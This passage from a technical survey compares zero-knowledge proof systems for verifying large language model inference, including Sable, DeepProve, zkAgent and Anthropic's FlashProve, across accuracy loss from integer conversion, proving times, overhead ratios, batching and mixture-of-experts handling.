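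A very small sum has to be multiplied by a power of two to reach that range, and the product could again wrap and let a false value through. In Sable's field, 130,050·2¹⁴ wraps around to 32,767, which is in the allowed range. A cheating prover could then pass off a sum of 130,050 as about 2, which would make the scaling factor about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this with an additional lookup, which shows that the prover multiplied only sums below 2¹⁶.

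### Where the proving time goes

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) breaks down proving overhead by operation. In its protocol for verifying the outcome of training, a developer commits to a trained model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. The proof covers a forward pass and none of the training steps, so its overhead is also informative about inference.

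For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, proving took 41 to 59 seconds on an A100.

| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |
| Multiplying queries by keys | 4.6–10.3 s |
| Weight matrices, including the output layer | 4.1–6.0 s |
| Activation functions | 3.0–5.0 s |
| Normalisation | 2.6–3.1 s |

The weight matrices take little time to prove even though they contain nearly all of the parameters, which is consistent with sumcheck proving matrix products quickly. The totals exclude the 138 to 206 seconds needed to commit to the weights, which the developer does once per model. They are also sums of separate benchmarks on synthetic data, so a complete proof for a real model could take more or less time.

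Softmax dominates the proving time because, with T tokens, each attention head produces T × T scores, and every score needs its own exponential. At 512 tokens, a layer with 32 heads has 8.4 million scores. Doubling the text to 1,024 tokens doubles the number of vectors to normalise but quadruples the number of scores. If softmax time grows at the same rate as the scores, the total proving time would at least roughly triple.

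A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so nearly half of the grid is unnecessary. Solberg divides the grid into tiles of 128 × 128 scores and drops those that lie entirely in the unused half. The number of scores still grows roughly with the square of the sequence length. For Qwen2.5-32B, the remaining tiles contain 346 million scores per layer at 4,096 tokens and 5.4 billion at 16,384, about 16 times as many. At the longer length, attention accounts for about half of Sable's work.

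### What conversion does to accuracy

Gailly and colleagues say that DeepProve proves GPT-2 and Gemma 3 without significant loss of accuracy. Yoon and colleagues' simulation supports this for GPT-2, whose perplexity did not change measurably when 16-bit tables replaced its nonlinear functions. Zhaohui Wang also measured a change of less than 10⁻⁴ with NanoZK's 16-bit tables. The failures in normalisation show that such results may not carry over to larger models.

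Solberg tested a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared Sable's integer version with two 8-bit formats that providers already use. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Same top token as the original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
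| 8-bit integers (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer version | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The exam scores fell only slightly, and the difference on GSM8K is about eight of 1,319 problems. But the most likely next token in Sable's version differs from the original's at about one position in seven. Its longer replies will therefore often differ too, so it matters which version a provider serves. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model differs from its 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

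Solberg replaced Sable's table-based softmax with a floating-point one and perplexity did not improve, so the table-based softmax is not responsible for Sable's loss. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys removed 37% of the gap, but Sable cannot currently prove that version. For the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, dividing the available precision better between queries and keys removed 53% of the gap without adding proving work.

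In general, activations need more precision than weights. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, 8-bit weights raised perplexity by less than about 20%, while 8-bit activations multiplied it by more than ten for most models. They recommend at least 12 or 14 bits for activations. 8-bit inputs are enough for Sable's matrix products, probably because Sable first rotates the vectors, which spreads unusually large values over many entries, and sets a separate scale for each token. Yoon and colleagues mostly used one fixed scale for a whole matrix.

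Extra bits add little proving time up to a point. For GPT-2, varying the precision of weights and activations between 8 and 16 bits hardly changed DeepProve's proving time, because the number of operations and lookups stayed about the same. But products of numbers wider than 16 bits can exceed a 31-bit field, and the prover then has to represent each number with several field elements.

### Proving floating-point operations directly

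Proving the original floating-point calculation would avoid these losses, but the prover would have to check every operation separately. Sumcheck cannot prove a floating-point matrix product, because the result depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001.

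Yoon and colleagues estimated how long floating-point proofs would take, using circuits that Ernstberger and colleagues published in 2025 for proofs about a person's location. They measured eight columns of each weight matrix in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B and scaled up the results. For a single token, the layer's seven weight multiplications would take 33.87 hours to prove, compared with a measured 95 seconds for the integer version in DeepProve. Across all 48 layers, that is about 67 days versus 76 minutes, excluding attention and the nonlinear functions. The floating-point proofs also needed 73 to 139 times as much memory.

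The gap would probably be wider for a whole reply, because only the integer prover can share its work on the weight matrices between tokens.

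## How are layers and tokens joined into one proof, and how long does it take?

GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with several matrix products, a softmax, two normalisations and many roundings. The proof system has to show that each operation was done correctly and that it started from the result of the one before. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could give valid proofs of layers 5 and 6 but start layer 6 from invented numbers instead of layer 5's output. For a long reply, the proof system also has to show that the model produced every token.

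### One proof for the whole pass

GKR connects operations by working back from the model's output to its input, so a prover can send everything as one proof. zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, does this for GPT-2. On a 16-core Intel Xeon server, proving takes 21.8 seconds and verification takes 0.35 seconds, and the proof is 101 KB. The matrices have 32 rows, so the input is 32 tokens long.

Working backwards makes poor use of multiple cores. In plain GKR, the challenges for one circuit layer depend on the messages about the previous one, so cores that finish early sit idle. zkGPT's prover commits to all the rounded results in advance. Each rounding check can then take its inputs from the commitment, so the prover can place checks from the whole model side by side in a few wide circuit layers. It also stacks the matrices from different products and proves the products together.

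Qu and colleagues call this rearrangement circuit squeeze. Without it, proving takes 36.5 seconds. They also merge pairs of successive roundings into one, and without that step proving takes 33.2 seconds. With both improvements, proving takes 21.8 seconds, of which lookups still account for 12.1.

The trace of a larger model does not fit in memory. Solberg handles this in Sable by going through the model twice, first to compute and commit to each layer's values, then to prove the claims from the output back to the embedding. The prover recomputes values when it needs them again, so it never holds more than one layer's trace, and it still produces a single proof.

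### Separate proofs linked by commitments

NanoZK has a separate proof for each layer. The prover first runs the model and commits to the vectors at every boundary between layers. If the boundary values are h₁ to hₙ, the commitment is

B = h₁G₁ + h₂G₂ + … + hₙGₙ + rU,

where the Gs and U are fixed public points on an elliptic curve and r is a random number that hides the values. B is a single curve point of about 64 bytes.

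The proof for layer 6 shows that the prover knows an input matching B₅, an output matching B₆ and weights matching the published weight commitment, and that the layer turns this input into this output. The verifier checks that the proofs for layers 5 and 6 use the same B₅. A prover who started layer 6 from numbers other than layer 5's output would have to open B₅ to two different sets of values, which the binding property rules out.

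The prover needs memory for only one layer at a time and can work on all layers in parallel. But the number of proofs grows with the number of layers, and the verifier has to check every proof. Zhaohui Wang also describes an audit that checks only the layers where errors do the most damage. Tampering in an unchecked layer would go undetected, as with Lim and Yong's partial proofs.

Wang's measurements come from one Xeon processor and cover small models. A complete block took 94.2 seconds at a vector width of 128. At a width of 256, attention alone took 184.3 seconds, and the combined circuit for the block ran out of memory at 64 GB. The feed-forward part takes about 6.3 seconds at any width up to GPT-2's 768, because its circuit has a fixed size.

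The times for GPT-2 are projections for a GPU that Wang did not use. One block would take about 68 seconds, and all 12 would take about 14 minutes in sequence or two minutes on 12 GPUs. Wang assumes that a GPU is 15 to 30 times as fast as the processor. The projected 25 seconds for attention corresponds to a 30-fold speedup, and a 15-fold speedup would give about 49 seconds. Running the layers in parallel on the processor gave a measured speedup of only 2.66 times.

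Verification is a weakness too. Wang projects about six minutes on one core to check a GPT-2 proof, a consequence of using inner-product commitments.

OpenLLM divides the model further, into single operations. Yang and colleagues give each kind of operation its own reusable proof protocol and combine these into a proof of the whole model, so developers can cover a new architecture with existing parts. The proofs are non-interactive, which is a practical advantage over the interactive protocols that Qu and colleagues used as baselines for GPT-2, where the prover and verifier exchange 2.24 GB and 6.85 GB of data. Yang and colleagues report smaller proofs and less verification work than earlier systems.

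### Merging proofs by recursion

With recursion, the prover can divide the computation into small pieces, prove each one and merge the proofs in pairs until a single short proof is left.

Yunxiao Wang's ZK-DeepSeek applies this method to DeepSeek-V3. Each proof is 32 to 36 KB and takes 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to verify. The measurements cover separate components of the model, with a 24-token input, on an Intel i9 workstation.

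| Component | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.3 hours |
| Rotating the queries to encode position | 5.4 hours |
| Softmax in one layer | 11 hours |
| One matrix product, 24 × 7,168 by 7,168 × 512 | 57 hours |

For the embedding, the prover made 768 small proofs at 2.44 seconds each, which comes to 31 minutes. Combining them took the other 49 minutes, about 60% of the total.

For the matrix product, 95% of the time went into the weight side. The matrix has 3.7 million weights, while each token passes through about 37 billion in DeepSeek-V3. Without the reuse that Wang proposes, which weakens the check, a full pass at the same rate would take around 65 years on the workstation. Wang expects a GPU version to be faster by several orders of magnitude.

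The slowness comes from this construction, which proves the hashing of every weight and builds the matrix product from small general-purpose circuits. zkGPT proves a product of similar size, 32 × 768 by 768 × 3,072, in 0.037 seconds on a single thread, not counting the weight commitment.

A prover can also use recursion only at the end, to shrink a finished proof. Solberg plans to do this for Sable, whose proofs are too large for most clients. The recursive proof would have to cover everything the verifier does, which for 4,096 tokens includes 4.2 million steps of the hash function BLAKE3. The only part of the recursive layer that exists yet is Solberg's circuit for these steps, which takes 2.8 microseconds per step and would therefore add at least 12 seconds.

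### One proof per token or one per reply

A provider could attach a proof to each token as the model generates it. If every proof covers the full pass, the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply requires proving passes over 1,000 positions, then 1,001, and so on up to 1,199. These passes total 219,900 positions, about 183 times as many as a single pass over the finished text.

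The prover could reduce the repetition by committing to the keys and values of earlier tokens and proving only the new position each time. But it would then repeat the work on the weight matrices for every token.

A single pass can replace the 200 because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Adding later tokens therefore does not change the vectors at earlier positions, so a pass over the finished text reproduces the scores from which the model chose each token. The proof has to enforce the mask, because otherwise the scores at a position could depend on the token they are used to predict.

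Quantisation can break this equivalence. In the earlier matrix, whose largest number is 6.35, 1.234 became 1.25. If a later token brings in the number 12.7, the scale for the whole matrix doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, and 1.234 becomes 1.2. The earlier positions then hold different values than they did during generation, so an honest provider's tokens might fail the check. Sable avoids this by using a separate scale for each token. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) derives its scales from the weights, so the scales do not depend on the input.

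In addition to checking the forward pass, the proof has to compare each token of the reply with the advertised model's scores at the position before it. Without this comparison, a provider could have a cheap model write all 200 tokens and then run the advertised model once over the result. The proof would still be valid, because the advertised model can be run correctly over any text. If that model's highest score was for "Paris" and the reply contains "Lyon", the comparison fails. Every token has to be compared, because checking only the last one would let the provider invent the other 199.

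*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls this attack laundering, but notes that the provider has done nothing wrong if every token passes the check. Production systems use the same technique, called speculative sampling, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model confirms them.

Song's own design checks a random sample of the computation and of the tokens, which lets the provider serve the model in its usual floating-point format. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times the proving work, and ensuring that every token is genuine would require a check at every position.

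### Published timings

zkAgent proves an entire transcript in one pass, including the lookup of token embeddings and the choice of each token. It also covers an agent's tool calls, by attaching zkTLS proofs for data from the web and zkVM proofs for programs. For GPT-2 and a transcript of 512 tokens, Wang, Lou and colleagues report 0.40 seconds per token, or about 205 seconds in total, and 0.42 seconds for verification. A run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds to prove and 0.28 seconds to verify.

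DeepProve also certifies the finished sequence. Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a model from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family. They reach 1,855 tokens per minute by dividing the work among several machines, but this does not reduce the total computation.

In the notes to DeepProve's code, Gailly and colleagues report lower figures of 67 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3. They measured these on a 24-core server with 504 GB of memory and no GPU. The higher figures may come from newer code or faster hardware.

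The evidence is more uneven for larger models. zkPyTorch, a compiler from the company Polyhedra, turns models written in the PyTorch framework into circuits. In 2025 its developers reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, from the IT company noze, notes that the zkPyTorch paper describes no experimental set-up, so the processor and sequence length are unknown. How the developers counted tokens also matters, because one zkPyTorch proof can cover several generated tokens, according to Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI*. If each token took 150 seconds, proving a 1,000-token reply would take almost 42 hours on one core.

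In August 2026 the startup Attestable published much faster results. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports that three mathematicians founded the company in 2025 and that it wants AI laboratories to use its proofs to show they meet security requirements. According to noze, Attestable's technical post reports speeds for Gemma 4 31B on one H100 of 53 tokens per second with one 16K-token sequence and 77 with four 4K-token sequences. The proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a processor checks them in 157 to 648 milliseconds.

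The post says that matrix products use 8-bit integers while the nonlinear operations stay in floating point. It gives 16K tokens as the current maximum and describes the results as alpha. It does not specify the proof system, the field, the parameters that determine soundness or the prover's memory use. As of 12 August, noze had found no public code for repeating the measurements, so readers have only Attestable's word for its claim of 100-bit security.

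Sable's results make Attestable's reported speed more believable. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, Solberg proved one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 398 seconds (41 tokens per second) and four sequences of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds (65 tokens per second). Sable has public code and a published soundness analysis, and Attestable's speeds are only 20 to 30 per cent higher on a model of almost the same size. Attestable also reports proofs many times smaller than Sable's and says they hide the model, which Sable's do not. The claims about proof size and hiding the model are therefore the ones that most need a published protocol.

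The table lists complete or partial runs with their conditions. The proving times for zkAgent, Attestable and FlashProve follow from the published speeds.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Verification | Proof size | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 32 | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB | One pass through the layers, without the choice of token |
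| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 512 | – | About 205 s | 0.42 s | – | The whole transcript, with every choice of token |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 512 | 24-core CPU | 7.6 min | 1.3 s | 10.7 MiB | Every generated token |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 512 | 24-core CPU | 19 min | 4.3 s | 27 MiB | Every generated token |
| NanoZK | One block, width 128 | – | One CPU | 94.2 s | About 1.8 s | 5.7 KB | One block |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | Desktop CPU | 57 h | 0.32 s | 32–36 KB | One matrix product |
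| zkPyTorch | Llama-3 8B | – | One CPU core | 150 s per token | – | – | Unclear |
| zkLLM | 13-billion-parameter model | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 1–3 s | Under 200 kB | One pass |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 16K | H100 | About 5 min | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.35–7.92 MiB | Inference, by an unpublished protocol |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 19 s | 134.8 MiB | Every generated token and the stopping rule |
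| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | About 221 s | – | 18.8 MB per request | One token per request by default |

A short proving time in this table can mean a fast prover, a small model, a short input or a narrow statement. zkGPT has the shortest time, but Sable's input is 128 times as long and its model has about 260 times as many parameters. NanoZK takes over four times as long as zkGPT to prove a single block, which is narrower than any of GPT-2's.

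Proof sizes differ partly because the smallest proofs use elliptic-curve commitments, while Sable's use hashing. The verification times of zkAgent and Attestable would be acceptable to a customer checking a reply on a phone, and an auditor with a server can easily handle Sable's 19 seconds.

### Why the reported speedups differ

zkGPT is the usual yardstick for newer systems. Wang, Lou and colleagues report that zkAgent is 767 times as fast. Gailly and colleagues give DeepProve an advantage of 20 to 60 times over the state of the art. Yet DeepProve's 174 tokens per minute come to 0.34 seconds per token, slightly less than zkAgent's 0.40. The two systems are about equally fast on GPT-2, and the reported speedups differ because the two teams count zkGPT's work differently.

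A factor of 767 implies that zkGPT would need 307 seconds per token, 14 times as long as the 21.8 seconds that Qu and colleagues measured. The most likely reason is sequence length, because a separate proof for each token in a 512-token transcript has to cover up to 512 positions instead of 32. Length may not explain the whole difference. In the same comparison, zkGPT's verification takes 4,361 seconds for the transcript, or 8.5 seconds per proof, compared with 0.35 seconds in the original measurements.

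In the notes to their code, Gailly and colleagues put zkGPT at about 0.05 tokens per second. This matches one token per 21.8-second proof, with no allowance for longer sequences. But the same proof covers a pass over 32 positions. That works out to 0.68 seconds per position, which removes most of the difference.

| How zkGPT's work is counted | zkGPT, per token | zkAgent's speedup | DeepProve's speedup |
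|---|---|---|---|
| A separate proof for each token of a 512-token transcript | 307 s | 767 | About 890 |
| One 32-token proof counts as one token | 21.8 s | 55 | 63 |
| One 32-token proof counts as 32 tokens | 0.68 s | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The largest factors come mainly from covering the whole reply in one pass, where zkGPT would need a new proof for each token. They are relevant to a customer who wants proof of a long reply. The bottom row better shows how much faster the underlying proof techniques have become, though it slightly understates the progress because the newer systems also prove the choice of each token and handle attention over 512 positions.

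Differences in hardware also complicate these comparisons. Qu and colleagues ran zkLLM on GPT-2 with an A100 and measured 15.8 seconds, faster than zkGPT. They argue that zkGPT uses its hardware better, because the GPU can do 312 trillion operations per second and the processor they used for zkGPT only about 10 trillion. But 312 trillion is the A100's peak for 16-bit matrix products, and a prover that calculates with 250-bit numbers cannot come close to that rate. The GPU's advantage in this task is therefore much smaller than thirtyfold.

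Zhaohui Wang compares NanoZK with zkGPT and zkLLM using their published figures, saying that neither has public code. But Qu and colleagues published zkGPT's code, and Anchuri and colleagues had already run zkLLM's. Wang also compares NanoZK's 43 seconds for a single feed-forward part with zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for all of GPT-2.

*Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's summary of a talk, reports that proving GPT-2 takes 1.5 seconds per token, down from 3,600 seconds three years earlier, and describes this as a tenfold improvement over the state of the art. This is slower per token than zkAgent or DeepProve, so either the count or the baseline must be different again.

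### The thousandfold overhead

Proofs of inference are often said to take at least a thousand times as long as inference itself. One source of this figure is *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023), which timed six proof systems on small multilayer perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers without attention. The paper first appeared in January 2023 but entered a public archive of cryptography papers in May 2026, so it is easy to mistake for a recent result.

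Cao and colleagues put one forward pass at about 0.008 seconds and its proof, using the method of an earlier system, zkCNN, at 0.6 seconds. As noze points out, the proof therefore takes only about 75 times as long, although the paper describes the difference as "on the order of a 1000x compute blowup". The paper's cost equations give the same ratio as the timings, but the individual times calculated from them are off by a factor of ten. Neither the 75x nor the 1000x figure is much evidence about transformers.

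In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for large models, and the summary of the AViD talk gives the usual overhead as more than a thousandfold. But in Solberg's measurements from November, a proof for models with 30 to 32 billion parameters takes only 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

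The overhead ratio depends on the inference time used as the baseline. Solberg divides by the running time of his own engine for Sable's integer model, so a faster engine would raise the ratio even if proving took just as long. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times prefill on a production system with eight H100s. Prefill uses a GPU very efficiently, and a provider normally spends more GPU time on each token it generates than on each prompt token, so the overhead would be smaller for a long reply.

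Money avoids some of these difficulties. At public GPU prices, Solberg calculates that the proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

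## How does FlashProve prove a 400-billion-parameter model on one GPU?

Sable's largest test models have about 32 billion parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released as open-source code in November 2026, proves inference of Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with twelve times as many. Anthropic developed it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that makes proof systems for blockchains. The developers call the work "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

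Like Sable, FlashProve combines sumcheck and hashing with an integer version of the model. Solberg describes its foundation as an interactive oracle proof, a protocol in which the prover sends long encoded tables and the verifier reads them at only a few random positions. FlashProve uses the Goldilocks field, whose prime is close to 2⁶⁴. A sum of half a billion fills a quarter of the range in Sable's field but is far too small to wrap around in Goldilocks. But each Goldilocks element takes up twice as much memory as an element of Sable's field.

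### Committing to the weights

Before it proves any replies, the provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them, which takes about 39 minutes on one H100. The developers started from a 4-bit version of the weights that a third party had published and converted it to an integer model, according to 孙 (2026), *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news article that summarises the technical report. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of files from this offline phase. Each client downloads 6.24 MB once, including the commitment and two supporting proofs.

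FlashProve is zero-knowledge, so the commitment has to hide the weights even after the provider has opened it many times. Schemes of this kind hide them by mixing random numbers into the encoding. Suppose the secret weight is 7 and the provider encodes it as the line 7 + 5x, where 5 is random. Opening the line at x = 2 reveals 17, which is consistent with any secret. Opening it again at x = 3 reveals 22, and anyone with both values can work out that the slope is 5 and the secret is 7. Using more random numbers allows more openings, but the number of openings is always limited.

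Solberg puts FlashProve's limit at 688,127 batches of requests. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, consistent with the roughly 16 million reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One GPU would need almost five years to prove that many. A provider using 1,000 GPUs for proofs would reach the limit in under two days and have to commit to the weights again. This would take little computing time, but customers would need to learn about each new commitment.

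Another disadvantage of hiding is that an open-weight model's public weights are not enough to reproduce the commitment, because it also contains the provider's random numbers. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the public weights alone.

### Proving after the reply

The provider sends the reply first and proves it later on separate hardware, so the machines that serve customers don't have to wait for the proof. The separate hardware runs the integer model over the complete record of the request and stores the trace of matrix products, roundings and nonlinear operations. It then proves that these operations used the committed weights and produced the output being checked.

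The customer, however, may act on a reply before the proof arrives. 孙 points out that if an attacker has tampered with the service, a user may receive a malicious answer before anyone detects it, and nobody can take back information that has leaked through a reply. A cautious customer can wait until the proof is verified, which would take about 75 seconds (58 for proving and 17 for verification) if the provider proves the request individually. In a batch of 24, the wait would be about four minutes, plus the time needed to collect enough requests.

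### Proving a mixture of experts

Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. In some of its layers, the feed-forward block comes in 128 versions, called experts. A small matrix called the router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring expert runs, together with one shared expert that every token uses. Each token therefore uses only about 17 billion of the 400 billion parameters (Solberg gives the exact number as 16.15 billion). FlashProve records only the experts that ran, so most of its work for each token grows with the number of parameters that token uses.

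The proof also has to cover the router's choice of expert, because otherwise a provider could save memory by loading only a few experts and sending every token to them. According to 孙, FlashProve checks that the router chose correctly without revealing which expert it chose. It does not hide the model's architecture.

Hiding a choice and proving it correct may seem to conflict, but a standard technique achieves both. Take a router with four experts, whose scores for a token are 3, 9, 4 and 7. The prover commits to one selection bit per expert, here 0, 1, 0 and 0, and proves that

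- every bit b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, and the bits add up to 1;
- the selected score, 0·3 + 1·9 + 0·4 + 0·7 = 9, is at least as high as every other score, using range checks on the differences 6, 0, 5 and 2;
- the weights in the matrix product are 0·W₁ + 1·W₂ + 0·W₃ + 0·W₄.

The verifier learns that some choice of bits satisfies all these conditions, but not which one. In the sumcheck for the matrix product, every term with a zero bit is zero, so the prover can skip the experts that did not run.

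Sable gains much less from a mixture of experts than FlashProve does. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 121.8 seconds on Qwen3-32B, which has no experts, and 84.7 seconds on the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a tenth as many parameters per token. He finds that Sable's proving time on Qwen3-30B-A3B, per active parameter and token, is 6 to 11 times FlashProve's. Part of the difference comes from FlashProve's shorter context, which leaves less attention to prove. Attention takes the same work to prove however few experts run. On models without experts, Sable takes about as long per active parameter as FlashProve.

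### Streaming the weights

Even at about 4 bits each, the weights take up 232 GB, and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights stay in the host computer's main memory. The prover copies one segment of the model to the GPU, does the work for that segment, and frees the space for the next. Pogorelec reports that this takes one 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of host memory, although Solberg puts the host memory at about 260 GB. Either amount is common in a data-centre server.

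The prover cannot leave the inactive experts in host memory for long, because a single request probably uses nearly all of them. A request of 1,024 tokens sends an average of eight tokens to each of the 128 experts in a layer. Copying 232 GB to an H100 takes about four seconds at the full speed of the GPU's connection to the host. The provider keeps only 2.15 GB from the offline phase, which is far too little to hold the encoded weights, so the prover presumably has to encode them again whenever it opens the commitment.

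### Sharing work across a batch

All requests in a batch use the same weights, so the prover can load and encode them once per batch. The requests also share the openings of the weight commitment. Each proof leads to claims about the weights at random points, and one set of queries to the commitment is enough for the whole batch. The limit on openings therefore applies per batch rather than per request.

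*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives speeds for three batch sizes, taken from the performance guide in the code repository. The times for 1 and 64 requests are calculated from those speeds.

| Requests in the batch | Total time | Time per request | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 s | 59 s | 17.4 |
| 24 | 221–226 s | About 9.3 s | 111 |
| 64 | 531 s | 8.3 s | 123 |

These figures roughly fit a fixed time of about 50 seconds per batch plus about 7 seconds per request. For 64 requests, this gives 498 seconds, slightly less than the measured time. If the provider proved a request alone, more than four-fifths of the proving time would then go to work that a batch could share.

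Larger batches offer little further improvement. At 7 seconds per request, the speed could not exceed about 146 tokens per second, no matter how many requests shared the fixed work. Memory also limits batch size, and the performance guide describes batches of 64 as unreliable on 80 GB GPUs.

### What 110 tokens per second means

The headline speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the windows. The batch has 24 windows of 1,024 tokens each, or 24,576 tokens in total, and takes 223 seconds. But by default, and in the main test, each proof checks only the token after its window. The batch therefore confirms 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

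The developers also tested proofs that check every token of a stored reply. 孙 reports that this took no measurable extra time, which is plausible because one pass already covers every position. The speed was 39.1 reply tokens per second. If the batch again had 24 requests and took 223 seconds, the replies averaged about 360 tokens.

Proving a 360-token reply one token at a time would take almost an hour of GPU time, even in full batches, while a single proof that checks every token in the reply takes about nine seconds. The slower method would prove more, because the whole-reply check accepts tokens that did not have the highest score.

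Each proof is 18.78 MB, thousands of times the size of the text it covers. Verifying it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so a customer would wait only slightly longer with an ordinary laptop than with a server.

### The overhead and its baseline

Pogorelec gives the overhead as about 72 times for typical runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is the GPU time that prefill took for the same requests when the developers ran Llama 4 Maverick in an 8-bit floating-point format on eight H100s, using the serving software vLLM. Proving takes 9.3 GPU-seconds per request, so a factor of 72 means that prefill took about 0.13. A busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently, which brings prefill down to about 0.10 GPU-seconds and raises the factor to 94, while the proving time stays the same.

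The overhead would be lower if the baseline included generating the reply. For example, if a generated token took ten times as much GPU time as a prompt token, a request with 664 prompt tokens and a 360-token reply would need 4.2 times as much GPU time as prefill alone, and the overhead would fall from 72 times to about 17. Proving single requests instead of batches would raise the overhead from 72 times to about 450 (58 GPU-seconds against 0.13).

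The overhead also depends on which serving software is the baseline. Solberg's overhead of 50 times for a 4,096-token sequence is relative to his own engine. He puts it at about 90 times relative to SGLang, another widely used serving program, running the model in 8-bit floating point. The two systems therefore have similar overheads relative to production software.

These ratios exclude the 24 CPU cores and the large host memory that FlashProve uses alongside the GPU. If an H100 costs $3 per hour, the GPU time for one request in a batch of 24 would cost about 0.8 cents.

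### VerInf and Maverick

Before FlashProve, only the open-source system VerInf had proved inference of Llama 4 Maverick. 孙 reports its results for a pass over 1,000 tokens on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia desktop computer.

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Proving hardware | One DGX Spark | One H100 and 24 processor cores |
| Tokens in the pass | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 58 s alone, 223 s for 24 requests |
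| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.78 MB |
| Verification | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 s on 24 threads |

杨 reports a speedup of 5,500 times, which is roughly the figure for the batch of 24. VerInf's figure is for one pass, so a single request is the fairer comparison, and for a single request FlashProve is about 900 times as fast. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because an H100 reads its memory about twelve times as fast as a DGX Spark, whose 128 GB of memory is also too small for the model's weights. The proving tasks differ as well, so we can't tell from the times alone how much better FlashProve's method is.

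FlashProve's proof is about 5,000 times smaller than the 93.6 GB alternative, and proof size does not depend on the machine's speed. A customer could not reasonably download a 93.6 GB proof, or spend most of a day verifying it, to check one reply.

*Maverick* (2026) describes another way to verify Llama 4's inference, using a protocol that happens to share the model's name. The server does no work beyond ordinary inference, and the client checks the results while the model generates the reply. The client stores the embedding table and values prepared for the checks, which total 3.3 GB, about 500 times as much as a FlashProve client downloads at the start. However, individual requests don't require making or downloading a large proof.

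### Restrictions on what it can prove

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, so a long document or a programming agent's working history would not fit. Longer texts would also slow it down, because attention would take up more of the computation.

FlashProve's default check works only for greedy decoding, and it has no check that a provider sampled tokens fairly. It also does not prove the stopping rule, so a provider can cut a reply short, as Solberg notes.

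A more basic difficulty is that the integer model's most likely token differs from the 16-bit original's about one time in 15 or one in 11, depending on the text. If a provider serves the original and a customer asks for proof of one token, even an honest provider will fail that often. If the differences occurred independently, a 360-token reply would have practically no chance of matching at every position, so a strict check of whole replies is impractical unless the provider serves the integer model. The looser check avoids many of these failures but gives a dishonest provider some room to change tokens.

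Song objects that these failures could also leak information, because whether the provider can produce a proof depends on values it wants to keep secret, such as how close two scores were. He argues that if a provider ever refuses to prove a reply for numerical reasons, an outsider who sends enough requests can learn something about those values from the pattern of refusals. The zero-knowledge property does not prevent this, because it covers only the proofs that the provider sends.

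### What the Lean proofs cover

杨 credits Anthropic's model Claude with a large share of the writing, programming, testing and review for FlashProve. Constantin reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the developers wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Lean files make up 95.2% of the repository, nearly 400 MB. Lean checks the proofs, so people only need to read the definitions and theorem statements to make sure they match what the developers intended.

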